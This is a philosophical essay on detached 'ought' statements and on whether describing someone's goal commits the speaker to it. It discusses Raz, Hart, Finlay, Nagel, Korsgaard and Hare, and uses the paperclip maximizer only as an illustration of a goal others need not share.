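People often say "should" while applying a standard they don't hold themselves. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagines going to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and telling him, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz isn't a vegetarian. In the passage, quoted in *Detached Statements* (McBride 2017), Raz explains that he doesn't think the meat is a reason against eating the dish, even for his friend, and doesn't mean to claim that it is. He is only telling his friend what ought to be done from a vegetarian's point of view.

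A vegetarian guest could use the same words to state her own opinion. Raz calls her statement *committed* and the meat-eater's *detached*. Some meat-eaters would say that the friend's convictions give him a reason to leave the dish, which raises the further question of whether we can acknowledge such a reason without sharing it. But the advice makes sense even if the speaker thinks vegetarianism is silly.

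### Kelsen's anarchist and Hart's two points of view

Raz wanted to explain how lawyers talk. A tax lawyer who thinks a tax is unjust can still tell her client that he ought to pay £80. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's theory had made such statements hard to understand. He held that a legal norm is valid only if people ought to do what it prescribes, and that an invalid norm doesn't exist. Anyone who describes valid law therefore has to say what people ought to do. Yet Kelsen also held that legal scholars only describe the law, and that even an anarchist could do so without approving of it. Carpentier explains in *Legal Statements* that this descriptive "ought" has puzzled many of Kelsen's readers.

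The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two points of view on a rule. People who take the *internal* point of view accept the rule as binding, follow it and criticise those who don't. Someone who takes the *external* point of view observes how others treat the rule without accepting it, and can report their behaviour ("Drivers here stop at red lights") or their attitudes ("Drivers here think they have to stop"). The tax lawyer doesn't seem to fit either description, because she doesn't accept the tax, and her client wants to know what to pay, not what officials think. Hart later agreed, somewhat reluctantly, that detached statements were a further category.

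### A plate of salmon

Raz rejects two simpler explanations of the advice: that it reports somebody's beliefs, and that it is a conditional with the "if" left out. To test both, suppose a friend gave up meat last month and mistakenly thinks that vegetarians may eat fish. The host serves salmon, and the meat-eater says, "You shouldn't eat that." The advice is correct by the usual vegetarian standard.

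The meat-eater's advice can't be a report of his friend's beliefs, because the friend believes he may eat the salmon. Raz makes the same point with the example of an Orthodox Jew who knows little about his religion's rules and asks a Catholic friend, an expert in rabbinical law, what he should do. The Orthodox man wouldn't need to ask if the answer were a report of what he already believed.

Treating the advice as a report of what vegetarians in general believe explains the salmon case better. But some winemakers clear their wine with isinglass, which comes from fish bladders, and "You shouldn't drink that" could be good advice even if no vegetarian had ever heard of isinglass. We could say that the speaker reports only the general rule that vegetarians accept and works out the rest. The advice would then be about what follows from the rule, whether or not anyone believes it.

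On the conditional explanation, the speaker means "If you are a vegetarian, you ought not to eat that." But the friend had tuna for lunch yesterday, so by the usual standard he isn't a vegetarian yet, and the conditional doesn't apply to him. We can fix this by changing the condition to "If you intend to follow the requirements of vegetarianism". He does intend to, so it follows that he ought not to eat the salmon, but the meat-eater doesn't believe that he really ought not to. McBride objects that an intention can't create an "ought" in this way, since intending to be a serial killer doesn't make it true that you ought to commit murders. Raz himself objects that a detached statement has the same grammatical form as a committed one. The speaker talks on the assumption that the rule is valid, without making it a condition.

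McBride proposes that "ought" governs the whole conditional: you ought to make it the case that, if you intend to follow the requirements of vegetarianism, you don't eat the salmon. The friend can comply either by not eating the salmon or by giving up vegetarianism, so it doesn't follow that he ought not to eat the salmon. McBride bases this requirement on rationality, which requires our intentions to fit together. But the mistaken friend's intentions already fit his beliefs, so he wouldn't be irrational if he ate the salmon. The advice was still correct before he heard it. McBride can reply that whether the advice is correct also depends on what the rules actually require. That seems right, but then the rules explain why the advice is correct, and the friend's rationality explains only why he should heed it.

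### "Ought" in inverted commas

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare described how people can use a moral word as if it were in inverted commas, to allude to other people's moral judgements without making one themselves. On this account, the meat-eater means that vegetarians would say you "ought not" to eat the salmon.

Martin Golding suggested that Kelsen's legal scholars use "ought" like this. Hart put the suggestion to Kelsen on a visit to Berkeley, but Kelsen rejected it, insisting that legal statements are about what the words of the law mean, not about the words themselves. The meat-eater's advice isn't about words either. If the only vegetarians in the world spoke only French, none of them would use the words "ought not", but the advice would be just as good. If we say instead that the meat-eater is alluding to what vegetarians *judge*, we are again treating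 the advice as a report of beliefs, and that account fails for the wine.

Hart then suggested a comparison with an interpreter. A German officer orders some prisoners of war to stand up, and the interpreter tells them in English, "Stand up!" He uses the words without giving the order himself. The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin objected that interpreters don't describe what they translate. Another difference is that an interpreter needs an order to repeat, whereas the meat-eater can give advice about a dish that no vegetarian has considered.

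### Does "ought" mean something different to the meat-eater?

Scott Shapiro finds detached statements mysterious. As he reads Raz, the vegetarian and the meat-eater express the same proposition, yet different things would make their statements true. Matthew Kramer thinks Shapiro has misread Raz. Mullins (2017), in *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law*, avoids the problem by using the standard linguistic theory of words like "ought", which owes much to Angelika Kratzer.

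According to this theory, the context supplies a set of possibilities and a ranking of them. "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in all the highest-ranked possibilities. For example, when a pitcher has thrown four balls, a baseball fan can truly say "It ought to be a walk", because the batter walks in every possibility that ranks highest under the rules of baseball. At the dinner party, the friend can eat the salmon or leave it. Leaving it ranks higher under vegetarian rules, but eating it would rank higher under a rule about pleasing the host. These rankings are of the same kind as Walter's ordering of worlds by stamps, and whether the speaker cares about a ranking doesn't affect which possibilities rank highest in it. If both guests use the vegetarian ranking, the same facts make both their statements true.

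People who say "ought" usually seem to endorse the standard they are applying. Mullins thinks this is a *conversational implicature*, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for something a speaker suggests without strictly saying it. If someone says that some of the guests are leaving, we infer that not all of them are. Similarly, people who tell others what to do usually accept the rules they cite, so listeners assume that they do unless there is evidence against it. The friend at Raz's dinner party has such evidence, because they know that Raz eats meat.

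Mullins applies four tests for an implicature. He uses examples from the law, but we can apply the tests to the dinner party:

- The speaker can cancel it. "By vegetarian rules you shouldn't eat that, though I see nothing wrong with it" isn't a contradiction.
- The speaker can add it without repeating himself, as in "By vegetarian rules you shouldn't eat that, and I think they're right."
- Rewording doesn't remove it. A stranger who says "You have a duty not to eat that" seems to endorse the rule as much as one who says "You ought not to".
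- The listener can work it out. He asked what to do, so he assumes that the speaker has mentioned the rule because it is worth following.

An implicature should pass these tests, but passing them doesn't prove that something is one. They are also easier to pass when the speaker names the standard, as Mullins's own examples do with the word "legally". If a stranger says, "You ought not to eat that, but there's nothing at all to be said against eating it," she seems to contradict herself. Mullins could explain that the listener, knowing of no other standard, first assumes that the stranger is applying her own, and then hears her deny that she has one. But a critic could say that "ought" on its own expresses endorsement as part of its meaning, and this example doesn't rule that out.

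Hart held something close to the critic's view about internal legal statements. He thought that someone who makes such a statement partly expresses her acceptance of a set of norms. Raz objected that this analysis can't account for detached statements, and that accepting a norm in Hart's sense would have to mean endorsing it morally. Toh's *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability* (2007) defends Hart against both objections.

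A defender of Hart could say a detached speaker simulates acceptance. The meat-eater reads the menu as if he were a vegetarian and says what he would then say. Mullins thinks it plausible that people do this, but leaves the question open. Hart also has a good answer to the objection about morality. He thought judges could accept the law because of tradition or a shared practice. Similarly, a woman who avoids meat only because her family always has can tell her children, with full commitment, that they shouldn't eat the ham.

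Luís Duarte d'Almeida doubts there was anything to explain. He thinks stating the content of legal rules is one of the normal uses of words like "ought". He may well be right, but a listener still needs some way to tell whether a speaker is only stating a rule or also recommending it.

### "You ought to use thinner wire"

In *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), Stephen Finlay analyses "ought" in terms of ends. *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement* (2014), an article based on one of the book's chapters, summarises the view. On this view, to say that someone ought to do something is roughly to say that a certain end is more likely if they do it than if they do anything else. Speakers often leave the end unstated.

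Suppose a paperclip maker has enough steel for 1,000 paperclips and wants at least 3,000. Wire half as thick has a quarter of the cross-section, so the same steel would make 4,000. His chance of reaching 3,000 is zero with the present wire and perhaps 95% with the thinner wire, which sometimes snaps. So the sentence "In order to make 3,000 paperclips, you ought to use thinner wire" is true, and someone who wishes there were fewer paperclips can say it.

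The words "in order to" also avoid the problem with the conditional. In *Oughts and ends* (2008), Finlay discusses Max, who ought to mingle with the crowd in order to evade arrest. Even if Max is trying to evade arrest, it doesn't follow that he ought to mingle, since he may have a duty to give himself up. Similarly, "In order to follow vegetarian rules, you ought to leave the salmon" is true whatever the friend believes about fish, and it doesn't imply that he ought to leave it for any other purpose.

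If the speaker doesn't state the end, the listener has to work it out. Finlay says we assume that people giving advice have the listener's own end in mind. Otherwise, we look for an end that everyone in the conversation cares about. Sometimes the speaker knows there is no such end but talks as if there were. Finlay thinks the speaker is then demanding that the listener share her concern, as when a parent announces, "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!"

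| What someone says to the paperclip maker | Situation | What he can infer about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| "In order to make 3,000 paperclips, you ought to use thinner wire" | A visitor is explaining how the steel could go further | Nothing about whether she wants more paperclips |
| "You ought to use thinner wire" | He has asked her how to make 3,000 | She is trying to help him do it |
| "You ought to use thinner wire" | He only wants strong paperclips, and she hates to see steel wasted | She cares about saving steel and expects him to care too |

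An adviser who helps the paperclip maker may want him to use thinner wire without caring how many paperclips there are. Similarly, the meat-eater can hope that his friend doesn't eat the salmon, because he wants his friend to live the way his friend has chosen. He temporarily adopts his friend's goal, but not the opinion that eating animals is wrong.

A speaker can even oppose the agent's goal. In one of Finlay's examples, Sadie has kidnapped Angie and forces her to fire one of two six-chambered revolvers at her own head. Sadie loaded one bullet into the left one and three into the right, so Angie thinks her chances of survival are 5/6 with the left and 1/2 with the right. But five captives have already fired the left one and lived, and nobody has spun the cylinder since it was loaded, so its next shot will be fatal. Bertie, a fellow captive who knows this and wants Angie to live, tells her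 that she ought to use the right one. Sadie knows it too, but she can sincerely tell Angie, "You ought to use the left one", meaning that this is the better choice given what Angie knows. Nobody would conclude from this that Sadie wants Angie to survive.

Finlay thinks that a detached speaker can still convey a conditional, although it isn't what the sentence means. After her arrest, Sadie might gloat that Angie ought to have used the right revolver. She would be suggesting that if she had wanted Angie to survive, she would have preferred Angie to use that one. The meat-eater likewise suggests that he would leave the salmon if he had his friend's aims.

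The theory is less convincing about ultimate ends. When a vegetarian says "You ought not to harm animals", the only end she has in mind may be that people not harm animals. She would then be saying that in order not to harm animals, you ought not to harm animals, which nobody could deny. Finlay accepts that such statements may be tautologies, though he admits that this is speculative. He says people use them to demand concern for the end, not to give information. But a meat-eater who answers "That's not true" doesn't seem to be denying a tautology. Finlay would have to say that the meat-eater is rejecting the demand.

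Other critics doubt that *Confusion of Tongues* defines "ought" without using evaluative terms, and Finlay answers them in *Reply to Worsnip, Dowell, and Koehn* (2020). But his explanation of endorsement doesn't need that definition. Mullins gives a similar explanation using rankings instead of probabilities. *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse* makes a more general case for separating the two issues, and suggests that evaluative language could work perfectly well even if no word's meaning included a practical role.

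### When a description carries endorsement

The evidence favours the view that descriptions with "ought" conversationally imply endorsement. Raz's advice and Sadie's remark are hard to explain if endorsement is always part of the word's meaning. But context also affects what the speaker says, because it determines which standard or end the "ought" is relative to. When the context doesn't indicate someone else's standard, listeners assume the speaker is applying her own, and the endorsement is then very hard to cancel.

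Naming the standard usually helps, but it doesn't always remove the implication. If you ask a friend what to do about a crime you witnessed and he answers, "Legally, you ought to inform the police", you will probably take that as a recommendation. If a student writes the same sentence in a law exam, the examiner can't tell from it whether she would go to the police herself.

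## The mountaineer whose ambition others need not share

The meat-eater could warn his friend off the salmon while thinking that the friend had no real reason to leave it. A describer can also think the reason is real. Suppose Edith wants to climb Kilimanjaro, and a clerk at her hotel, who has no interest in mountains, says that she has a good reason to train. He thinks that she would be making a mistake if she ignored this reason, not just that she would be breaking climbers' rules. In 1970 Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can sincerely say this and remain neutral about whether she succeeds. He later gave up that view about ambitions, but he still held that pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop.

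### Practical solipsism

A solipsist believes that his own mind is the only one. In a chapter of *The Possibility of Altruism* called "Solipsism, Dissociation, and the Impersonal Standpoint", Nagel argues that people who would never deny the existence of other minds can still be solipsists about reasons. With Edith as the agent, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If Edith really regards herself as one person among others who are equally real, she can make any judgement about herself impersonally, as a judgement about somebody in the world. The only thing she leaves out is that this person is her.
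2. When Edith judges "I have reason to climb", she accepts a justification for climbing, and accepting it can move her to pack her boots.
3. The impersonal judgement that a certain Edith has reason to climb must therefore include acceptance of a justification too, and must be able to move whoever makes it.
4. If the reason is purely agent-relative, the impersonal judgement can't do this. "Anyone has reason to pursue her own ambitions" leaves Edith unmoved until she adds "and I am Edith".
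5. So anyone who accepts purely agent-relative reasons is a practical solipsist, because she finds a kind of justification in her own case that she can't find in anyone's case when she considers it impersonally.

*Nagel's Internalism* quotes the passage in which Nagel says that a practical solipsist's impersonal judgements lack "acceptance of a justification". If the argument works, it also applies to the clerk, since he and Edith can make the same impersonal judgement. Anyone who truly described Edith as having a reason to climb would then already have some reason to want her to succeed.

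Nagel also gave a more everyday argument. Suppose I am tormenting a stranger, who asks how I would like it if someone did that to me. I would resent it as well as dislike it, and in resenting it I would be assuming that my dislike gave my tormentor a reason to stop. But to him I am just some person. So I must think that anybody's suffering gives other people a reason to stop it, including the suffering I am causing now. This argument is persuasive about torment but much less so about mountaineering, because Edith can be disappointed that the clerk won't carry her bags and still not resent him.

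Nicholas Sturgeon criticised the solipsism argument in a 1974 article, *Altruism, Solipsism, and the Objectivity of Reasons*. Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, calls the criticism decisive and traces the argument's trouble to its "frail semantic foundations". The argument depends too much on what happens to a claim about reasons when we restate it in impersonal terms. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, which contains *Nagel's Internalism*, likewise singles out for re-examination the claim that impersonal judgements include acceptance of a justification.

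The third step does look like the weak one. Two judgements can attribute the same reason to the same person and still lead people to act differently. A bystander who believes that John Perry is spilling sugar doesn't check her own cart, but that doesn't make her a solipsist. Similarly, Edith can believe that the clerk has reason to pursue *his* ambitions in exactly the sense in which she has reason to pursue hers. She then thinks he is as real as she is, although his ambitions don't move her.

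Thomas tries to revive Nagel's conclusion with a different argument. He imagines an impersonal being who knows every fact about two people, A and B, including what it is like to be each of them, and who controls what both of them do. It has no reason to favour A. When it then enters A's mind, it seems to have learned that it is A, which would give it a reason to put A's happiness first. Thomas replies that it has learned nothing, since it already knew that A feels like A, so "it's mine" can't add a reason.

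This conflicts with Lewis's case of the two gods, who know every fact about their world and can still learn which god they are. Even if Thomas is right that self-location isn't information, his conclusion depends on the further assumption that only information can affect one's reasons. Someone who thinks Edith has a special reason to pursue her own ambition thinks the reason comes from her relation to the ambition, whether or not she learns anything by noticing that relation.

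Nagel gradually weakened his position. *The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard, 1993) quotes a postscript to the 1970 book in which he says that the argument shows at most that every agent-relative reason has a corresponding agent-neutral one. The agent-relative reason might still have some force of its own. On this view, the clerk has a reason to want Edith to reach the summit, but Edith may have an extra reason. By the end of the 1970s, Nagel thought the clerk might have no reason to want this.

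### A world with no centre

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, his Tanner Lectures at Oxford, Nagel (1979) treats objectivity as a method of understanding. We step back from our view of something and form a new conception that includes the old view as part of what it describes. In physics, for example, we notice that a thing's appearance depends on how it affects our bodies, so we look for a description that creatures with other senses could share.

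The result is a *centreless* conception of the world, in which no position is privileged. Nagel thinks it can include minds as well as bodies, as long as we don't try to reduce experiences to physics. I can think of my own point of view as one among many, just as I can think of where I'm standing as one place among many. Such a conception will always leave something out, because we could have a full theory of a cockroach's sense of taste and still not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. Nagel still counts that taste as real, and concludes that reality contains more than we can understand objectively.

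Like Lewis's map without a dot, a centreless description of the world includes Thomas Nagel but seems to leave out the fact that he would express as "I am Thomas Nagel". Nagel's solution is that every person is also an "objective self", a subject able to think about the world from no position in it. When he thinks "I am Thomas Nagel", he recognises that the subject who forms this impersonal conception also sees the world through Nagel's eyes.

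In ethics, stepping back should lead us to revise our values rather than our beliefs. From this detached standpoint, we ask which of people's apparent reasons are real and whose reasons they are. Nagel now says that agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons are both objective, since we can understand both from outside the agent.

He also says what each kind of judgement commits us to. If I judge that something has agent-neutral value, I judge that everyone, including me, has a reason to want it. If I judge that something has agent-relative value, I am committed only to thinking that people have reason to pursue it when it is related to them in the right way. I needn't want them to pursue it, and I have to want it for myself only if it is related to me in that way.

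The clerk can therefore believe that Edith has a reason to climb without having a reason to help her. But unlike Raz's meat-eater, in making this judgement he commits himself to thinking that she would be mistaken to give her ambition no weight, and that he would have a reason of the same kind if he came to have an ambition like hers.

### Why pain is different

Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns after a fire. The man says he understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain can give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel calls the question crazy, because the awfulness of the neighbour's pain is the reason.

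Nagel compares three hypotheses about pain. If pain gave nobody any reason, we couldn't even say that a man has reason to keep his hand off a hot stove. If it gave a reason only to the sufferer, I would have to believe that I have a reason to take aspirin for my headache, but that there is no reason for me to *have* an aspirin. Nagel finds this very peculiar, and prefers the view that severe pain gives anyone a reason to want it to stop. If you and a stranger are both injured, the stranger is in much worse pain, and you have one dose of painkiller, Nagel thinks you should give it to the stranger simply because the stranger's pain is worse.

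An egoist wouldn't find the remark about aspirin peculiar. She could say that there is a reason for me to have the aspirin, and that it's a reason for me. Nagel admits that she wouldn't be contradicting herself. He finds the badness of pain self-evident, so it's hard for him to support it with anything more certain, and he argues that the burden of proof is on people who deny it. For him, the impersonal badness of pain is just the fact that there is reason for anyone to want it to stop, so he doesn't need to say that pain has some mysterious extra property.

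This argument is weaker than the one he gave in 1970, but probably better. The earlier argument held that merely judging that someone had a reason would motivate whoever made the judgement, while this one holds that what pain is like motivates us. A nurse who writes "The patient in bed 4 wants the pain to stop" has reported a goal without saying that anyone has reason to help. If she has a reason to help, it comes from the patient's burns and not from the form of her report.

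### The pianist and the climber

The Kilimanjaro example comes from *The View from Nowhere* (1986). In the lectures, Nagel uses someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist and someone who wants to play all the Beethoven piano sonatas by heart. The pianist's reason to practise may be as strong as his reason to relieve a headache. But almost nobody else has a reason to care whether he practises, while anyone has a reason to want his headache to stop.

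To explain the difference, Nagel distinguishes two ways in which a value can depend on a desire:

- It is agent-neutrally good that, if a person wants X, she gets it.
- If a person wants X, then her getting it is good relative to her.

The first formula gives everyone a reason to satisfy the desire, and the second gives a reason only to the person who has it. Nagel thinks the first fits desires that simply come over us, such as the desire to be rid of a pain, and the second fits desires we adopt, though he stresses that this division is rough. The value of playing the sonatas depends on the pianist's aims and history. An outsider can understand the pianist's perspective and acknowledge the reasons that arise within it, but can't accept them as his own without taking up that perspective.

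The rule about adopted desires isn't enough on its own. Suppose Edith grew up looking at Kilimanjaro and has wanted to climb it since she was five. She never chose the ambition, but that doesn't seem to give the clerk a reason to carry her bags. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list two other marks of this kind of agent-relative reason: not everybody shares the value behind it, and that value isn't attached to what a life is like from the inside. As Korsgaard explains Nagel's later account, a person has the authority to make her own inner states matter to everyone, but not things outside her. If I want a statue of myself on the campus after my death, nobody else has a reason to put one up just because I want it.

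A bystander may still have other reasons to help a person with an ambition. On Nagel's view, they come out like this for Edith:

| What Edith would get | Does the clerk have a reason to want it for her? |
|---|---|
| Relief from a severe headache | Yes, because pain is bad whoever has it |
| The freedom and means to have projects of her own | Yes, because everyone needs these, whatever their projects |
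| Pleasure at succeeding, or no disappointment at failing | Yes, but a fairly weak one |
| The summit itself | Not just because she wants it |

The third row explains why Nagel thinks it would be better if someone who can never learn the sonatas didn't want to. The wish will only frustrate him. A drug that removed the wish would prevent the frustration just as well as success would, but the pianist wants to play the sonatas, so he and the bystander care about different things.

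A strict utilitarian could say that if Edith's reaching the summit doesn't make the world better, even she has no reason to climb and should get rid of the desire. Nagel accepts that this view is consistent, but he rejects it because he sees no motive for it except a wish to remove perspective from everything of value.

Nagel goes further about people who want to run 26 miles without stopping. He doesn't think they are irrational, but he says their reasons make sense only within a value system "completely alien to me", and he hopes it stays that way. So he thinks some reasons are opaque to outsiders, who can't see what makes them reasons. The goal isn't opaque, since Nagel states it himself, including the distance, but he can't find anything in it that would count in favour of running.

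### Korsgaard and the reasons we can share

Korsgaard thinks Nagel gives up on the runner too quickly. She asks why people have their ambitions, and uses the example of her own wish to write a book on Kant's ethics that every ethics class will require. On Nagel's account, she seems simply to want her book on the reading list, and writing a good one is the means. But she wouldn't be satisfied if her book were bad and teachers required it anyway. She thinks *someone* should write a book on Kant good enough for every class to require, and she wants to be that someone. Only the second part refers to her. If that part were a separate source of reasons, she would have a reason to stop other Kant scholars from finishing their books, which she calls a perversion of ambition.

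Korsgaard recognises that this doesn't fit every ambition. A mountaineer doesn't think that the mountain needs climbing, and a collector of stamps or barbed wire needn't believe that the universe is better for the collection. She answers that they can still explain themselves. A climber may talk about the views, the struggle with the weather and the challenge of overcoming her fears. She doesn't think that climbing is worthwhile merely because she wants to do it. If she says only "I just want to", she isn't giving her reason, and may have given up on making herself understood.

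Korsgaard calls her position *intersubjectivism*. She holds that values arise between people, rather than existing independently of us, as in the view she calls *objective realism*, or belonging to each person privately. On her view, we should help others with their ends out of respect for the people who have them, whether or not we find those ends valuable ourselves. She doesn't think this obliges us to serve everybody's ambitions at once. But if Edith's bootlace snaps at the start of the trail and the clerk has a spare in his pocket, Korsgaard would say that Edith's need gives him a reason to hand it over. Nagel could say that the clerk has a reason to save her from disappointment, but for Korsgaard the main reason is that Edith is a person trying to do something.

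She distinguishes four degrees of sharing another person's end:

1. The clerk agrees to help Edith because the climb is her end.
2. He trusts that there must be something interesting about climbing, since it interests her.
3. He sees what is interesting about it.
4. He comes to have the end himself.

People can stop at the third degree, as someone may learn to appreciate what a school of painting was trying to do and still not enjoy the pictures. This matters for what a description commits us to, because the third degree lies between reporting a goal and endorsing it. At that degree, the clerk could describe Edith's goal much better than he did at the start and still choose to stay at the hotel.

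However, Edith's explanation may not capture her whole goal. Korsgaard admits that people who love an activity don't love just the general features they mention. A balloon flight would also give Edith a view and frighten her, but she wants to climb. Similarly, a man who loves his wife for her wit wouldn't be content to swap her for someone equally witty. An outsider who understood only the features would predict that Edith would accept the balloon flight instead.

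Korsgaard's strongest evidence that reasons can't be private property is another of Nagel's examples. After a car crash on a lonely road, you need a car to get your injured friends to hospital, and the only one belongs to a frightened woman who has locked herself in her bathroom. She might tell you where the keys are if you twisted her grandchild's arm. The reason not to do so is a constraint like the one on Franz, and Nagel classifies it as agent-relative. Korsgaard objects that the child could then have no grounds for complaint. If Edith ignores her reason to climb and stays in bed, the clerk may think her foolish, but it's none of his business, whereas twisting the child's arm is obviously the child's business.

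That seems right about the child, but the reason could still be agent-relative. "Keep your promises" also refers back to the agent, and the person who received the promise can complain if the agent breaks it. Who may complain is a separate question from whether the reason refers back to the agent. Korsgaard says in a note that she doesn't deny that every reason is either agent-relative or agent-neutral in form. She disagrees with Nagel about where reasons come from. She also concedes that she hasn't explained why we must recognise others as persons, only what follows once we do.

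### Would a wish for paperclips pass?

A human who collects paperclips would pass Korsgaard's test as easily as one who collects barbed wire. He could show us a rare Norwegian design, or explain how a bent wire grips paper without tearing it. Walter is a harder case because he wants there to be more stamps, no matter who owns them. We would understand him if he said that stamps give pleasure to the people who handle them. But if he would be just as happy with a billion stamps sealed in a vault forever, he may have no reason to give except that he wants them.

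Walter can give some reasons for his goal before he runs out, but the paperclip maximizer can give none. It can tell us why it needs steel, but it wants paperclips for their own sake. This can't be enough to fail the test, since human explanations end somewhere too. If someone asks Edith why she likes a wide view, she may have no answer, but her listeners usually don't ask, because they like views themselves. Another maximizer would find "There will be more paperclips" a complete explanation, and would be baffled by the view. So whether a goal is intelligible in Korsgaard's sense depends on the listener as well as on the goal.

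She could accept this, because she thinks people who share an ambition form communities with values of their own. But when she says we should try to share the ends of others, she appeals to a "distinctively human capacity to take an interest" in whatever we find around us. We have no such common ground with the maximizer. We might still owe it something if we could treat each other as persons, so the tormentor's question matters again. If we took the maximizer's steel and asked how it would like to be in our place, it would calculate how many paperclips it was losing. It needn't resent us or think we had wronged it, and appealing to our resentment wouldn't give it a reason to leave our steel alone.

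On Nagel's account, too, the maximizer's goal doesn't give the rest of us a reason to make paperclips. Paperclips are outside the maximizer, like the statue on the campus, and it has no authority to make them matter to everyone. This holds even though the maximizer never chose its goal, which might seem to give us all a reason to make paperclips under Nagel's rough rule about involuntary desires. If the maximizer suffered when it ran out of wire, Nagel would say that we had a reason to relieve the suffering, but we might do that without making any paperclips.

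## The driver, the bicycle and taking on another's preference

Nagel's hotel clerk can see that Edith has a reason to climb Kilimanjaro and still have no wish to help her. R. M. Hare thought full understanding would change what the clerk wants. He argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that nobody can fully know what another person prefers without acquiring an equally strong preference about what should happen if they were in that person's place. If he was right, an outsider who describes a goal without taking on any of it hasn't fully understood it.

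In Hare's example, a driver wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. The driver would like to move it, and the owner mildly prefers that he leave it where it is. Suppose the driver's preference has a strength of 5 and the owner's a strength of 2. Hare more or less assumed that we can compare such strengths between people, though many would dispute this.

### From her aversion to his

Hare's argument takes the driver through four steps:

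1. The driver imagines being the owner. He has to imagine having her body, character, beliefs and desires as well as her bicycle.
2. He realises that in her place he would object to the move with a strength of 2. He therefore comes to prefer, with a strength of 2, that nobody move the bicycle *in the case where he is the owner*.
3. If he says that he *ought* to move it, he is prescribing the same act for every exactly similar situation, whoever plays which part. So he can't prescribe moving the bicycle in the actual case and leaving it in the imagined one.
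4. He weighs the two preferences against each other. Hare says that "both the conflicting preferences are mine", so the driver can treat the conflict as if the car and the bicycle both belonged to him and he had to choose between two inconveniences.

If the driver's preference for moving the bicycle has a strength of 5 and the owner's aversion to his moving it has a strength of 2, he should move it. If the owner has a bad back and her aversion has a strength of 8, he should leave it where it is. Preference utilitarianism, the view that we ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, gives the same answers. Hare believed he could derive this view from the logic of moral words and the facts about what people prefer.

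The second step matters most for describing goals. Allan Gibbard called the principle behind it *conditional reflection*. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, formulates the principle as the claim that if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. Hare endorsed Gibbard's reconstruction of his argument, remarking that Gibbard, "unlike many writers, gets me right" (quoted in Daskal 2019, *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*).

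The principle is most convincing when applied to suffering. Suppose a man says he knows exactly how much an operation without anaesthetic would hurt and how desperately he would want it to stop, but doesn't mind whether it happens to him. We'd suspect he hadn't really imagined it.

### Knowing a desire without having it

People often understand a desire perfectly well without sharing it, and Hare's principle allows for this. A torturer may know how badly his victim wants him to stop, and use that knowledge to make things worse. The principle says only that the torturer must want the torture to stop in the case where *he* is the victim, and presumably he does. Similarly, the nurse can know what Anna wants without wanting to eat Anna's lunch. To refute Hare, we need someone who fully knows what he would want in some situation and doesn't want it for that situation.

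Rabinowicz gives the example of a sadist. I know that if I were a sadist, I would want to cause pain, but I don't now want my sadistic self to get his way. In a more ordinary case, a woman who knows she'll want to drive home after six drinks may give her keys to a friend beforehand, because she doesn't want that later wish to be satisfied. Daskal notes that Hare denied we can keep this critical distance from our preferences. Daskal is unsure whether we can, but the woman's case suggests that we can.

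Hare's defence of the principle relies on the word "I", which he thought was "not wholly a descriptive word but in part prescriptive". On his view, calling somebody in an imagined situation "I" expresses a special concern that his preferences be satisfied. This goes beyond Kaplan's rule, on which "I" only refers to the speaker. Hare's view would explain why it mattered so much to Anna to find out that she was the patient on the whiteboard.

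But a severely depressed man can say "I am going to lose my job" and not care, without misusing the word "I". Hare did limit his claim to normal, clear-cut cases. In these, he says, someone who imagines being mistreated in another person's place now has the same aversion to it as that person has. He infers this from the claim that calling somebody "I" expresses at least considerably more concern for that person's preferences than for other people's. But greater concern doesn't guarantee a preference of equal strength, which the driver needs to weigh 2 or 8 against his own 5.

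Rabinowicz suggests treating conditional reflection as a requirement of rationality instead, perhaps for people who are fully integrated and confident in their preferences. Under a similar principle for beliefs, if I know that I'd believe something in a certain situation, I should already believe it on the assumption that I'm in that situation. Bas van Fraassen showed that a bookmaker could exploit someone who violates that principle by offering bets that together guarantee them a loss. Rabinowicz once suggested that the same might be true of preferences. However, the proof works only if the situation has some chance of arising, and there's no chance that the driver will be in exactly the owner's position.

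Hare could also say that an experience matters equally in any situation where we have it. Rabinowicz anticipates this answer in *Odwracanie ról* (2010), a reply to Krzysztof Saja. Hare held that only experiences matter, and that they are as strong in a realistic dream as in waking life. Rabinowicz objects that this is just Hare's own view of what matters, and can't support a principle that is supposed to bind everyone.

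None of this matters much in the bicycle case, because the owner's preference is reasonable. The paperclip maximizer is more like the sadist. If I were built to melt down hospital beds for wire, I'd want to melt them down, but knowing that doesn't make me now want the beds melted in the case where I am the machine. A more cautious principle might cover only preferences we consider well informed about what matters, but it would rarely require anyone to take on the maximizer's preference.

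### Two preferences about two different cases

Even if we grant conditional reflection, the rest of the argument has a gap, which G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson found independently and Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. The driver wants the bicycle moved in the actual case, where he is the driver, and left alone in an imagined case where he is the owner. If he moves it, he gets what he wants in the actual case and changes nothing in the imagined one. The preferences would conflict if he really owned both vehicles, but he doesn't.

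Hare can reply that a moral judgement has to be the same for the actual case and the imagined one. The driver therefore tries extending his preference for moving the bicycle, which has a strength of 5, to the imagined case, where it outweighs an opposing preference of 2. If the owner's aversion has a strength of 8, it outweighs the driver's preference, so he extends the opposing preference to the actual case and leaves the bicycle where it is.

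This works for two people but not for three. In Rabinowicz's example, a lecturer wants to cycle to the office, with a strength of 4. Two students are waiting there and would rather he drove, with strengths of 3 and 2. When he imagines being each student and extends his own preference to that case, it outweighs the 3 in one case and the 2 in the other. A preference utilitarian would add all three preferences together and tell him to drive, since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1.

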